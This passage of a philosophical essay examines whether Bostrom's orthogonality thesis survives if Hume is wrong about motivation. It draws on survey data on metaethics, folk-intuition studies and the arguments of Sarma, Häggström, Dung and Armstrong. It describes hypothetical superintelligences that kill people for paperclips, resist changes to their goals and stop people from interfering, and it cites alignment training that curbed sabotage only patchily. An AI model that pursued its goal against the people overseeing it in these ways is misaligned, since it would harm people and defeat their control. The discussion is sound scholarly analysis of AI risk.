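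Kutasov and colleagues also found that training on near-copies of the tests improved test scores but not performance on broader audits, while the advice training improved both. Lindsey (2026), of the Anthropic team that studies the inner workings of models, was more pessimistic. He wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. If the good conduct came from a general belief that sabotage is wrong, it should have spread to every case the model recognised as sabotage. Patchy improvement looks more like a set of habits. The inference is weak, though, because many people sincerely believe in honesty but are honest only in some parts of their lives.

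### Whether a trained system can respond to norms

Sarma (2026), in *Agency and Architectural Limits*, argues that no training of this kind could give a language model a real commitment to doing right. The argument, in outline, runs:

1. To respond to norms, a system must treat some acts as forbidden whatever it would gain, and must stop when it is about to commit one.
2. Training on human feedback reduces every value to a single score and shapes the system to maximise it.
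3. A system that maximises a single score will trade any value for enough of another, and stops only when stopping scores higher.
4. So a system trained in this way can't respond to norms.

Sarma compares an autopilot with a human pilot in a storm when the instruments contradict each other. The autopilot keeps calculating the best course from the contradictory readings. The pilot stops relying on them, but not because a calculation favored stopping. The requirement that some acts be ruled out resembles McDowell's claim that when a kind person has reason to help a friend, the fun of a party they would miss doesn't count as a reason against helping.

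The weak point is the move from step 2 to step 3. A process that selects by a single score needn't produce a system that calculates with one. Natural selection favours whatever leaves the most descendants, yet on Heylighen's account it produced animals with many separate mechanisms and no overall score. Training could similarly produce a network that almost never writes a blackmail letter, however much it stands to gain. Sarma would call this mimicry of a norm, but would then need to explain how anyone could tell it from a real norm.

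One of Reblitz-Richardson's results partly supports Sarma, who distinguishes rules, which anyone can list in advance, from norms, which apply to cases nobody foresaw. In scenarios where following a written rule would harm an absent third party, OLMo-3 and GPT-OSS-20B became *more* likely to follow the rule when they reasoned before acting. They seem to have responded to the rule but not to its purpose. Meta's model responded more sensibly, moving towards contacting the person who could approve an exception.

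If Sarma is right, a trained model could know every norm people have and not be bound by any of them. Sarma would call it an instrument, not an agent, but an instrument that makes paperclips could still turn people into paperclips. Sarma's argument also covers only systems shaped entirely by optimization. Sarma allows that an artificial system with a different design, including an alarm that halts it at a forbidden act, could be a genuine agent, and Bostrom never denied that such a machine was possible.

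## What philosophers and the public believe about moral motivation

Evidence from brain-injured patients and language models has not settled whether anyone can sincerely judge an act wrong and be wholly unmoved by that judgment. Philosophers who know the arguments also disagree. An outsider deciding how seriously to take the motivating-belief objection might start with how many experts accept its premises.

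### The PhilPapers survey

The best figures come from a survey that David Bourget and David Chalmers ran in October and November 2020 and reported in *Philosophers on Philosophy* (2023). They invited 7,685 philosophers, and 1,785 (23%) completed the survey. In six English-speaking countries, they invited the regular staff of philosophy departments that had at least four members and taught undergraduates. Elsewhere, they invited only philosophers who published in English.

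All respondents answered forty main questions, including one on moral realism and one on moral motivation. The question on moral motivation offered a choice between moral internalism and moral externalism, which holds that a person can sincerely judge an act right and have no motivation at all to do it. The question on practical reason was one of sixty additional questions, each of which went to a random sixth of the respondents, though the others could volunteer to answer it.

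The table gives the percentage who accepted or leaned towards each answer. To compare the results with their first survey, in 2009, Bourget and Chalmers used only responses from leading departments of the kind they had surveyed then.

| Answer | All respondents, 2020 | Leading departments, 2009 | Leading departments, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral realism | 62.1 | 56.4 | 59.9 |
| Moral anti-realism | 26.1 | 27.7 | 25.8 |
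| Internalism about moral motivation | 41.0 | 34.9 | 29.6 |
| Externalism about moral motivation | 39.3 | 29.8 | 33.2 |
| Aristotelian view of practical reason | 38.7 | – | – |
| Humean view of practical reason | 30.6 | – | – |
| Kantian view of practical reason | 18.9 | – | – |

The first column leaves out people who skipped a question or didn't know the issue, and counts people who chose two answers under both. The other two columns do the reverse, so their figures are lower and can be compared only with each other.

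Realism has a clear majority, but internalism and externalism have nearly equal support. According to the survey's website, another 11.7% of those who answered the question about motivation were undecided, and 6.3% found it too unclear to answer. A fifth of all respondents skipped it or said they didn't know the issue well enough.

Externalism overtook internalism in the leading departments between 2009 and 2020, probably without many people changing their minds. Among the philosophers who took part in both surveys, the two views tied at 34.7% in 2009 and at 32.6% in 2020. Newer members of those departments seem to account for most of the change.

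The question on practical reason was new in 2020, and 888 people answered it. Bourget and Chalmers gave them the labels Humean, Kantian and Aristotelian without definitions. Roughly, Humeans are instrumentalists, Kantians think reason itself constrains our ends, and Aristotelians think practical wisdom includes seeing what is worth pursuing. Fewer than a third chose the Humean view, so a defender of the orthogonality thesis can't present instrumentalism as the view of most experts, though the thesis doesn't depend on instrumentalism.

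Bostrom needs to know whether reasoning from beliefs alone can produce a new final desire, but Bourget and Chalmers didn't ask about that in their survey. Whether a respondent is an internalist or an externalist doesn't settle it, because an internalist could think that moral judgments produce desires or that they are desires, and an externalist could hold either the weak or the strong Humean theory.

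### How many accept realism and internalism together

One argument that a superintelligence would have to be moral needs both realism and internalism to be true. Dung reports that in 2020, 65.35% of metaethicists, who study the nature of morality, leaned towards realism, 41.18% towards internalism and 44.80% towards externalism. These percentages fit the 228 metaethicists that Bourget and Chalmers report. They match 149 of 228 people for realism and, if seven gave no answer on motivation, 91 and 99 of 221 for internalism and externalism.

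These figures don't show how many people hold both views. Let R be the share who are realists and I the share who are internalists. Treating both as shares of one group:

R + I − 1 ≤ share holding both ≤ the smaller of R and I

The share who are both internalists and realists is at most 41.2%, which would require every internalist to be a realist. It is at least 6.5%, because the shares of realists (65.35%) and internalists (41.18%) add up to 106.5%. If the two views were independent, the share would be 0.6535 × 0.4118, or about 27%.

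Dung expects realists to lean towards externalism, which would make the share smaller. PhilPapers' *Highest linear correlations*, from the 2009 survey, supports him. Among all 931 philosophers who took part, moral realism and externalism had a correlation of 0.194, on a scale where 0 means no connection and 1 a perfect one. Realism and internalism should then have a correlation r of about −0.194, and for yes-or-no answers:

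share holding both = R × I + r × √(R(1 − R) × I(1 − I))

This gives 0.269 − 0.194 × 0.234, or about 22%. The figure is rough, because the correlation comes from an earlier survey of philosophers of every kind, some of whom gave answers other than yes or no. But it doesn't depend heavily on the strength of the correlation. It would be 27% with no correlation and about 18% with one twice as strong.

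Realists have a good reason to lean this way. If moral facts exist regardless of what anyone cares about, it isn't obvious why learning one should motivate everyone who learns it. Non-cognitivists can accept internalism more easily, because they think a moral judgment is something like a desire rather than a belief. They can do so without thinking a superintelligence would discover any moral facts, so their support for internalism doesn't help Bostrom's critics.

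Support for the kind of internalism the argument requires is probably even lower than 22%. Dung points out that many internalists hold only the weaker view that moral judgments motivate people who are rational or psychologically normal, and a machine might be neither.

### Asking the public

Philosophers' intuitions about people who lack moral motivation may come from their theories. In *Motivational internalism and folk intuitions*, Björnsson, Eriksson and colleagues (2014) tried to check this by collecting the intuitions of people who had no theory to defend.

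In an early survey, Shaun Nichols asked 26 undergraduates about John, a psychopathic criminal of normal intelligence who has killed people for their money. John says he knows that hurting others is wrong but doesn't care. Asked whether John really understands that it is wrong, 85% said yes. Nichols took this to count against Michael Smith's view that moral judgments necessarily motivate rational people.

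Björnsson and colleagues asked 93 people who do small paid tasks online the same question, word for word. Only 48% said yes. Among 40 American college students, 50% did.

They also thought the story was a poor test. John might feel a slight pull not to kill, which his other desires outweigh, and that is all most internalists require. People might also credit a murderer with understanding because they want to blame him. And internalism is a claim about what someone believes to be wrong, which may differ from what he understands to be wrong.

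So they wrote a new story about Anna, who is buying a phone. The cashier shows her two identical phones at the same price and says that if she takes the left one, $20 will go to starving children in Sudan. Anna judges that not taking it would be "morally wrong", but she has no impulse to take it and tells the cashier she doesn't care which one she gets. In the story, she lacks compassion and empathy. Because the left phone would cost her nothing extra, readers can't suppose that selfishness outweighed a weak moral motive.

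Each participant answered one question about Anna. Of those asked whether she *understands* that it is wrong not to choose the left phone, 76% said yes. Only 46% said that she *believes* it is wrong, and 49% that she *herself thinks* so. The answers therefore depended heavily on the verb, and Nichols had used *understands*, the verb most favourable to externalism.

The researchers then changed the story for other groups, mostly with 30 to 90 people per question. The table shows the percentage who said yes.

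| Anna's situation | Understands it is wrong | Believes it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| She wants the other phone, struggles with herself and feels guilty later | 85 | 80 |
| A personal crisis has left her listless and she no longer cares about anything | 81 | 70 |
| She is a psychopath | 76 | 46 |
| She is unmoved and the story gives no reason | 55 | 36 |
| She calls things "wrong" only because most people do, and is unmoved | 51 | 45 |

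The listless Anna resembles Eve, who lost the will to help her uncle. Most people thought Anna still believed her choice was wrong, although the story says she felt no impulse to choose differently. That is hard to reconcile with simple internalism. People seem to assume that moral beliefs normally come with motivation, and to allow exceptions when they can see what prevented it. Björnsson and colleagues think this best fits the weaker, conditional kind of internalism, though they call the evidence far from conclusive. The difference between 46% and 36%, for instance, could be due to chance.

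They suspect that people who say a psychopath has moral beliefs may mean only that she knows what others call wrong. As support, they cite the 45% who also said "believes" of a version of Anna who merely copies how other people use the word "wrong". They conclude that most people, and possibly nearly all, have an internalist idea of moral belief.

The "herself thinks" question gives a reason to doubt the "nearly all". Only 20% said that the copying Anna herself thinks her choice is wrong, compared with 49% for the psychopath. So people could tell a borrowed opinion from a person's own, and about half of them still credited the wholly unmoved psychopath with an opinion of her own. (In a smaller Swedish sample it was about a third.)

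An earlier study by two members of the same team had suggested the opposite. Strandberg and Björklund's *Is Moral Internalism Supported by Folk Intuitions?* found surprisingly little support among ordinary people for the best-known versions of internalism. In the later paper, the team criticised that study too, because its stories left room for some moral motivation. They also thought that participants who said a person "could not" think an act was required might have meant only that this was unlikely.

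People may use "believe" in two ways. *In the Thick of Moral Motivation* calls the dispute between internalists and externalists a false dichotomy caused by an ambiguity between "thick" and "thin" belief. If thick belief includes some personal commitment and thin belief is only taking something to be true, the psychopathic Anna could have only the thin kind. That would explain why the public divides so evenly over her. It would also mean that some internalists and externalists agree about what goes on in Anna's mind but disagree about what to call it.

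The paperclip maker resembles the psychopath more than the listless woman, because it never had any moral motivation to lose. But Björnsson and colleagues asked only about a human being, and people may be less willing to attribute moral beliefs to a machine.

### How much weight the numbers can bear

Bourget and Chalmers say that surveys like theirs can help future historians and can give philosophers solid grounds for saying which views deserve to be taken seriously. They think it is unclear whether philosophy tends to converge on the truth, so they don't claim that philosophers' opinions are a guide to it.

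Their own check for question-order effects gives a reason for caution. They found that 80% of respondents took moral judgments to be beliefs when that question came before one about the origin of concepts, but only 61% did when it came after. This was one of 9,900 comparisons, and they leave open whether the effect is real. If it is, about a fifth of philosophers' answers to a central question about morality could depend on what they had just read.

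The people who replied may also differ from those who didn't. Bourget and Chalmers corrected for gender and area of specialisation, which changed the figures for realism and moral motivation by at most about two points. They couldn't correct for differences they hadn't measured, and both the questions and the respondents came mostly from English-language analytic philosophy.

Bourget and Chalmers list no significant differences between metaethicists and other philosophers on moral realism or moral motivation, so deferring to specialists doesn't change the overall result. Specialists in some other fields do differ greatly from their colleagues: 78% of philosophers of religion accept theism, compared with 17% of other philosophers, perhaps because believers are more likely to choose the subject.

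The polls of the public can show only that people's ordinary idea of a moral belief includes motivation, at least in normal cases. If it does, people may refuse to say that the paperclip maker believes killing is wrong, but their refusal wouldn't make the machine less likely to kill.

The arguments matter more than the head count, so an outsider shouldn't treat 22% as the probability that realism and internalism are both true. But the head count is still a reason to be wary of extreme confidence. Someone who is certain that a superintelligence would discover moral facts and be moved by them is certain of two claims that probably fewer than a third of metaethicists accept together. Most metaethicists would also disagree with someone who rules this out on the grounds that moral realism is obviously false.

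## Whether the orthogonality thesis falls if Hume is wrong

Even if Hume is wrong and some agents can reason from beliefs alone to a new final desire, a superintelligent paperclip maker could still be possible. The strong Humean theory is about every agent, whereas the orthogonality thesis requires only that each combination of intelligence and goal be possible for some agent.

A single exception refutes the strong theory, and Roberta would be one if the film about the textile workers gave her a desire she had no trace of before. Her case doesn't refute the orthogonality thesis, because a critic of that thesis has to show that there is a large range of goals that no possible mind above some level of intelligence could have.

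Bostrom uses this difference when he describes several ways a mind could be extremely intelligent and keep a strange goal even if some beliefs motivate by themselves. Critics have objected to all of them.

### A desire strong enough to win

Bostrom's first suggestion is that the agent might have a standing desire strong enough to outweigh whatever its beliefs made it want. Suppose a machine's desire for paperclips has strength 100, and its belief that killing people is wrong gives it a motive of strength 10 to avoid killing them. Let s be the share of all the paperclips it could make that a plan would produce, and let m be 1 if the plan spares people and 0 if it doesn't. The machine scores each plan like this:

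score = 100s + 10m

| Plan | s | m | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use everything, including people | 1 | 0 | 100 |
| Leave people half of the resources | 0.5 | 1 | 60 |
| Leave people a twentieth of the resources | 0.95 | 1 | 105 |

The machine would give up as much as a tenth of its paperclips to avoid killing people, but it would kill everyone rather than give up more. If its desire for paperclips were a hundred times stronger, the limit would be a thousandth. So if moral beliefs produce a motive of some fixed strength, a strong enough desire can always reduce that motive's influence to almost nothing.

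But the moral motive still decides between plans that produce the same number of paperclips, so the machine has a second final goal. If every superintelligence had to have this second goal, none could want *only* paperclips, and Bostrom would have to rely on the words "more or less" in his thesis. The second goal could also matter a great deal to people. A machine that could reach other stars might lose far less than a thousandth of its paperclips by leaving the Earth alone, provided nobody on Earth could get in its way.

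Some critics say this suggestion concedes very little to Hume's opponents. A motive is strong or weak only relative to other motives, so they think Bostrom has allowed only that some beliefs might motivate weakly, which makes Hume almost right. This criticism is fair for the machine in the example, but Bostrom isn't committed to saying that beliefs motivate weakly in all minds. Moral beliefs could motivate people powerfully, and he would need only one possible mind that had a stronger motive than its moral beliefs.

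If the moral belief always ranks first, the machine compares plans on m and uses s only to break ties. A plan that spares everyone and makes one paperclip beats a plan that kills everyone and makes 10³⁰ paperclips. Raising the strength of the desire for paperclips from 100 to a billion doesn't change the ranking. In a 2014 post on Philosophical Disquisitions, Danaher expects a staunch moral realist to take this view and say that true moral beliefs would overwhelm an agent's supposed final goals.

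Critics of the thesis don't always choose between the two rules. A forum post called *If Moral Realism is true, then the Orthogonality Thesis is false* argues that intelligent agents tend to acquire true moral beliefs, and that these constrain their goals. A footnote gives two versions of the second claim. In one, judging an act wrong gives an ideally rational agent a decisive reason against it. In the other, the judgment produces some motivation, which other motives could outweigh. The post admits that this version doesn't guarantee that intelligent agents will be moral.

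The stricter rule also has trouble with uncertainty. If any chance of wrongdoing outranked everything else she wanted, a woman who was 99.9% sure that eating honey is fine could never eat it for pleasure if she could have jam instead. The realist could say that only confident moral beliefs rank first, perhaps those above 95%. But then a machine that stayed 90% sure that killing people is wrong could still kill them, and it is odd that a motive that could be outweighed just below 95% should outrank everything just above it.

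The biggest difficulty is that moral beliefs would have to rank first in every possible superintelligence, and this would not follow even if they ranked first in all decent people.

### Intelligence without the moral beliefs

Bostrom's second suggestion is that a mind could be as intelligent as you like without acquiring the beliefs that motivate. Danaher found this odd in 2012, but two years later he thought it harder to defeat and compared it with an argument by the philosopher Alvin Plantinga. Plantinga argues that natural selection favours whatever helps genes survive, and that this doesn't guarantee minds that form true beliefs. Likewise, skill at getting what one wants might not guarantee true beliefs about everything. Danaher adds that many people reject Plantinga's argument, and that engineers would presumably build AIs to form true beliefs. But Bostrom needs only the claim that intelligence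 doesn't guarantee true beliefs about *morality*.

Critics have a good reply, which is that a machine has to understand people to get past them:

1. A machine that threatens people must predict how they will try to stop it.
2. People act partly on moral truths, so predicting them well requires grasping those truths.
3. Whoever grasps moral truths is moved to act on them.
4. So a machine capable of defeating people would be moved not to harm them.

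If this worked, it would rule out most of the combinations that worry Bostrom, leaving only machines whose goals never brought them into conflict with people and machines so powerful that what people did would make no difference to them.

Step 2 is the weak point. An atheist historian can predict how a medieval monk will behave during Lent without believing in God, because she needs only beliefs about what the monk believes. Likewise, to predict how people will behave, a machine needs only beliefs about what they call wicked. The critic could reply that people sometimes reach new moral conclusions, and that only someone who thinks morally could foresee them. But a machine could follow the reasoning people would go through and predict their conclusions, and those predictions would still be beliefs about people.

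Müller and Cannon (2021) raise a related objection in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*. They imagine a superintelligence whose goal is to win at Go. Bostrom's supporters expect it to realise that it can't win if someone turns it off, and that it could improve its chances by killing everyone. Müller and Cannon ask why it wouldn't also realise that killing everyone is bad.

The mathematician Olle Häggström answered them. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, separates being able to consider a claim from coming to accept it. A superintelligence could consider any claim that people can. But more intelligence makes a mind *less* likely to accept that the moon is made of green cheese, because it isn't. So whether the machine would accept that killing everyone is bad depends on what "bad" means:

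- If it means "leads to fewer wins at Go", the claim is false and the machine will reject it.
- If it means "breaks more of the Ten Commandments", the claim is true. The machine will accept it and go on playing, since it doesn't care about the Commandments.
- If it refers to an objective badness that moves whoever recognises it, accepting the claim would stop the machine.

Only the third meaning helps Müller and Cannon, and the dispute is about whether any such badness exists.

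Bostrom argues that even if there are objective moral facts that motivate anyone who fully comprehends them, an agent could be superb at planning and still lack some faculty needed for full comprehension. According to Dung, the philosopher Peter Railton casts doubt on this by suggesting that the abilities to respond properly to evidence and to ethical considerations may have a common root. If they do, engineers couldn't easily remove the ethical ability without damaging general intelligence. This hypothesis is reasonable, but Railton doesn't claim that every way of building a superintelligence would make it moral.

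Lacking a faculty could therefore handicap an agent without making the agent impossible. Yudkowsky's *Orthogonality Thesis* distinguishes a weak form of the thesis, that an agent pursuing paperclips is possible, from a strong form, that such an agent needn't be twisted, inefficient or defective in any way. A paperclip maker that planned worse because it couldn't comprehend morality would fit the weak form but refute the strong one.

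Yudkowsky defends the strong form with a thought experiment. If aliens offered people a million dollars for every paperclip, people would have no special difficulty working out how to make lots of them. A machine that wanted paperclips for their own sake would face the same questions about steel and factories, so it should be able to answer them just as well. The questions do seem to be the same, but that doesn't show that a mind that wanted only paperclips would be as easy to create as one that made them for money.

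Bostrom's remaining suggestion is that a superintelligence might be too alien to have anything like beliefs and desires. Danaher finds this hard to imagine, partly because it is unclear what would count as something like a belief. On Smith's account, any state that disposes a system to bring something about is a desire, so an alien mind with a final goal would have at least one. The suggestion works better if the mind lacks anything like a *moral belief*, but it then becomes a version of Bostrom's second suggestion.

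### Whether a cleverer mind would drop the goal

Many people feel that this debate misses the point, because a mind far more intelligent than any human would notice that paperclips aren't worth having. They admit that we can imagine a superintelligent paperclip maker, but they don't think this shows much. After all, we can also imagine a mind that reasons superbly about everything except evolution, which it rejects, yet we would expect a real superintelligence to accept evolution.

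The comparison is a good answer to anyone who relies on imagination alone. But a mind that rejected evolution would keep making bad predictions about bacteria and fossils, which would give it evidence of its mistake. Wanting paperclips doesn't lead to any bad predictions. A critic who thinks some goals are irrational, as Parfit thought about indifference to pain on future Tuesdays, can still accept that no amount of intelligence would correct them.

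Bostrom argues that a paperclip maker would resist changes to its goal. Häggström extends this point to a machine that reflects on the goal itself. Suppose something prompts it to ask whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal. It will still judge which goal is better by the number of paperclips, so in most situations it will keep the goal it has.

People do change their goals, which seems to count against this. Dung suggests that people's real final goals may be drives such as hunger and the need for oxygen, which they never revise. This seems doubtful, since hunger strikers put a cause ahead of food. His better reply is that even if human goals aren't separate from reasoning, the goals of AI systems may come from a separate process, such as a reward function that engineers wrote.

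The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an intelligent machine couldn't step back, apply a more fundamental measure of value, and switch goals. Häggström replied that the goal of a machine that did this would have been, all along, to make paperclips until something worthier turned up, and not simply to make paperclips. He later conceded that there was some circularity in this reply, because it assumes that a mind can have a stable final goal of the ordinary kind, which his opponents deny.

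He was right to concede it. The machine in his story judges every possible goal by the desire it already has, as the strong Humean theory predicts. The story shows how a Humean machine would behave, so it can't help someone defend the orthogonality thesis without relying on Hume.

### Häggström's chain and Dung's reply

Häggström had already examined the orthogonality thesis for weaknesses, moral realism among them. Häggström (2019), in *Challenges to the Omohundro-Bostrom framework for AI motivations*, judged the criticisms "far from conclusive". The later paper spells out what a moral realist would need to establish:

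1. There is an objectively true morality.
2. Any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn what it is.
3. Any sufficiently intelligent agent that knows what it is must act on it.

Häggström calls the combination "the Moral Realism Tall Order". If it is true, the machine will presumably give up its goal of making paperclips, unless making them is morally right. He is sceptical of the combination, and philosophers dispute all three of its parts.

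Dung grants all the realist's premises, including an internalism with no exceptions, on which anyone who sincerely judges that she ought to do something is motivated to do it. He still thinks the conclusion doesn't follow. A professor of moral philosophy might write excellent papers, give wise advice and be completely unmoved by any of it. Internalists usually accept that such a person could exist, but deny that her statements express genuine moral judgments. Perhaps when she calls an act "wrong" she means only that other people call it wrong, or perhaps she never fully acquired the concept.

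According to Dung, internalism is a claim about what counts as a moral judgment, not a prediction about what intelligence will cause. So if a superintelligence says that killing is wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips, internalism implies only that the remark wasn't a sincere moral judgment. Dung observes that this "is not comforting".

This seems decisive against anyone who derives step 3 from the meaning of "moral judgment". A realist could reply that a superintelligence would have to make genuine moral judgments because it would otherwise miss some facts. But whatever the professor and the machine are missing makes no difference to any prediction or plan, so an agent can lack it without being any less intelligent in Bostrom's sense.

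Yudkowsky thinks that only a universal form of internalism, like the one Mackie found in Plato, contradicts the orthogonality thesis. He discusses a version that is supposed to be true by definition. Its defenders could say that the paperclip maker doesn't truly understand what is right, or isn't truly intelligent, even while it builds a shell of solar collectors around a star. These replies change what we call the machine without changing its abilities. Yudkowsky points out that a defender could instead claim that every paperclip maker must have some defect that makes it less *capable*. That claim would challenge the orthogonality thesis, but a definition of rightness can't support it.

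### Armstrong's direct argument

Bostrom mostly answers objections to the thesis. Stuart Armstrong, then his colleague at Oxford, tried to argue for it directly. He avoided the question of moral realism because he thought nobody could currently settle it by experiment. His *General Purpose Intelligence* defends a restricted version of the thesis, that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal, as long as the goal isn't hopelessly complicated and doesn't concern the agent's own intelligence.

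Armstrong starts with AIXI, a mathematical definition of an ideal agent that predicts its environment and chooses actions to earn as much reward as possible, whatever the reward is for. No real computer could run AIXI, so he imagines an agent with AIXI's impossible resources that wants, say, paperclips, and that tries to design a machine that could exist in our world and would make as many as possible. If it succeeds, such a machine is possible. Anyone who denies the thesis must therefore say that for some goal even this designer would have to fail. So would a human society with a million years and every incentive to build such a machine, every form of training, and every course of evolution.

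This puts a heavy burden on the critic. Nothing AIXI learns changes its reward, because its definition contains no step that could change it. A critic can object that AIXI never grasps moral truths, but Bostrom's second suggestion requires only a superb planner that doesn't grasp them. The gap in the argument is that nobody can run AIXI, and perhaps all the shortcuts that make intelligence computationally feasible also bring certain values with them. Yudkowsky replies that a critic would then have to believe that designers can make a planner efficient if it works out how to protect life, but never if it works out how to make paperclips.

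Armstrong's other main argument concerns an Oracle, a superintelligence that only answers questions. Engineers could attach an Oracle to a machine of ordinary human intelligence whose goal was to make paperclips. The machine would ask the Oracle what each action would lead to and choose the one that would produce the most paperclips, so the pair would behave like a superintelligent paperclip maker. Armstrong therefore argues that if the orthogonality thesis is false, nobody can build an Oracle.

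That argument is a little too quick, because someone who thinks that great intelligence brings moral motivation would expect the Oracle to refuse to answer the machine, or to lie to it. Such a critic could still accept that Oracles are possible, but would have to believe that no system could answer factual questions extremely well without also caring what people did with the answers.

For machines that people could build, Armstrong defends only the claim that high intelligence puts very little constraint on what an agent wants. He doesn't claim to have proved that people could build a superintelligence with any goal they liked.

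### What would all have to be true

The replies to Bostrom show how much anti-Humeans would have to establish before the thesis fell:

1. There are truths about what is worth doing, and they condemn a large range of goals.
2. Every agent above some level of intelligence, in Bostrom's sense, comes to believe these truths.
3. The beliefs it acquires are of the sort that motivate, however anyone built it.
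4. The resulting motive outranks or removes every conflicting desire, however strong.
5. Every agent that intelligent has beliefs and desires, or something close enough for conditions 2 to 4 to apply.

If condition 2 fails, a paperclip maker can be ignorant of morality. If condition 3 fails, it can be like the unmoved professor, and if condition 4 fails, it can be moved by morality, but not enough. Showing that Hume was wrong about human beings establishes only part of condition 3. Someone who gave each condition a 70% probability, assuming the ones before it, would give all five about 17% (0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17).

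A critic may not need to rule out every paperclip maker. Häggström describes a picture, which he credits to Armstrong, in which a machine's goal changes as the machine learns and revises itself. On Bostrom's view the machine could settle on almost any goal, and on the Tall Order it would always settle on the one that morality prescribes. But there might be several goals it could settle on, depending on where it started. Designers would then have some choice about a superintelligence's goals, though less than Bostrom supposes, and much would depend on whether any of those goals were good for people.

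A critic can also make a weaker claim, about likelihood. *If Moral Realism is true, then the Orthogonality Thesis is false* concludes only that superintelligent agents are very likely to be moral, and it concedes that the weak form of the thesis could still be true. This is the more sensible way to use an anti-Humean view. If beliefs about right and wrong regularly create desires in the sorts of machines people build, the thesis could be true and tell us very little about those machines.

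### Why Hume would not be enough

The strong Humean theory is about where new final desires come from, so it implies nothing about which desires a very intelligent mind can start with. Suppose a mind could learn enough to become superintelligent only if it started out curious about everything and fond of its teachers. Every superintelligence would then have these desires without having reasoned its way to them. Hume would be right, but a superintelligence that wanted only paperclips would be impossible.

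Dung thinks this kind of objection could undermine the thesis. A critic has to show that an agent must have certain final goals before it can have, or learn, certain abilities. Heylighen tried to show this by arguing that minds need values to pick out what is relevant. Yudkowsky answers that a paperclip maker doesn't need to be curious to do science well, because it knows that science will lead to more paperclips. That is convincing for a machine that can already plan, but less so for one that is still learning and may not yet know what will turn out to be useful.

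Hume's theory also allows all rational minds to share a final desire from the start, as Smith's desire-rationalist and Lewis's Desire by Necessity suppose. Such a desire could have a large effect on behaviour, as in Bostrom's example of a machine whose final goal is to realise whatever values someone has written down and sealed in an envelope. Petersen (2020), in *Machines learning values*, uses this example to show how a machine can learn what to value while its final goal stays the same. The machine's behaviour might change completely as it found out more about the writer, which is consistent with the strong Humean theory. If every possible superintelligence had "do what is right" as its final goal in the same way, the strong theory would be true and the orthogonality thesis false.

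Petersen also adapts Hume's argument to machines:

1. To learn is to adjust something in response to a measure of error. (A knock on the head may improve someone's thinking, but it doesn't count as learning.)
2. Measuring error requires a standard.
3. So if a machine learned a new "final" goal, it must have judged that goal by some further standard, which was its real final goal all along.

Petersen treats this as a problem to solve and hopes that designers could combine many simpler final values into a complicated, learnable one. But even if the argument is sound, a final goal can change in other ways.

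In another of Häggström's stories, a stronger machine that wants to preserve ecosystems captures the paperclip maker and reads its code. The captor threatens to smash the paperclip maker and destroy every paperclip it comes across unless the paperclip maker adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems. If it agrees, the captor will build and maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips. The paperclip maker calculates that agreeing leads to more paperclips and rewrites its goal. At every step it acted on a desire it already had, as Hume would expect, and it still gave up its final goal.

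Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, use cases that depend on an agent's surroundings to separate two versions of the thesis. The strong version is that more or less any goal can go with any level of intelligence in *every* environment. The weak version is that for each combination there is *some* environment that allows it. The story about Mount Kebnekaise is a counterexample to the strong version only. (Yudkowsky's strong and weak forms are different, since they concern the design of the agent.)

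Something other than reasoning or threats might also keep goals from lasting. Yudkowsky reports that Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, thinks there is a significant probability that only some goals can stay stable in powerful systems that reflect on themselves. For example, a system that keeps retraining itself may be able to check its progress only on goals that concern its own sensory data. Goals that are good for people might then be among the unstable ones. Hume's theory doesn't address this possibility, because the system would lose the desire through retraining rather than reasoning.

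To get from Hume to the thesis, Bostrom would need a further principle, roughly that any goal can go with any amount of intelligence unless something prevents it. Yudkowsky offers some support for this by arguing that if it takes a million bits to describe a mind, there are 2^1,000,000 possible minds, so the claim that some mind has a given property has that many chances to be true. Yudkowsky admits that this argument is very generic, since it works equally well for any property. A large number of possible minds also doesn't help if the properties can't occur together, just as none of the infinitely many whole numbers is both odd and divisible by four.

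### Assuming Hume to be on the safe side

Danaher is inclined to accept some version of the objection that moral beliefs motivate. But he knows there are decent arguments against both realism and internalism, and the danger is great if the objection is wrong. He therefore advises proceeding for now "as if" the orthogonality thesis were true. Häggström similarly argues that nobody should give the Tall Order a probability of exactly 0 or 1. The chance that it is true reduces the risk from superintelligence but does not remove it.

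*What might superintelligences value?* (Oxford University Press, 2015) takes issue with this kind of caution, which presupposes Hume because that is where the danger seems to lie. The essay suggests that even if Kant is right and superintelligences converge on the correct values, they might not be friendly, because nobody knows what the correct values are. In trying to understand the universe, superintelligences might discover some cosmic purpose to which people are irrelevant, and reluctantly set people aside to pursue it.

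Häggström recounts a more concrete example of how this could happen, from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. If the true morality required producing as much pleasure as possible, a machine that acted on it would turn all the matter it could reach into whatever arrangement feels the most pleasure per kilogram, and human bodies are presumably not that arrangement. Bostrom suggests that designers who still had a choice could compromise by keeping the Milky Way for people and devoting the rest of the universe to pleasure.

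The Oxford University Press essay argues that even trying to build friendly machines is risky. A reliably friendly superintelligence would have to understand from the inside what it is like to have goals that others can frustrate, to enjoy things and to suffer. That would make it a rational agent, and if Kant is right, the values of rational agents converge. A narrow machine that was only very good at getting results would not change in this way. So people who tried to make superintelligence friendly could end up worse off than if they had left it alone.

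The essay is right that convergence could be bad for people. The last step of its argument is weaker, because it assumes that a machine nobody tried to make friendly would be fairly safe. Bostrom gives reasons to doubt this, arguing that nearly any final goal gives a capable machine reason to acquire resources and to stop people from interfering. A machine that only aimed to make paperclips would still have reason to acquire steel, even though it would not be converging on anything.

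The essay's objection shows that assuming the thesis is only partly cautious. As Yudkowsky explains, the thesis has two practical consequences: if designers fail to make a machine good, it won't become good by itself, and if they succeed, its intelligence won't stop it from being good. Planning on the first is prudent when the truth is uncertain, but planning on the second means trusting that a machine with kind goals will keep them however much it learns. If Hume is wrong, it might not, so careful designers would have to test whether the kindness lasts.
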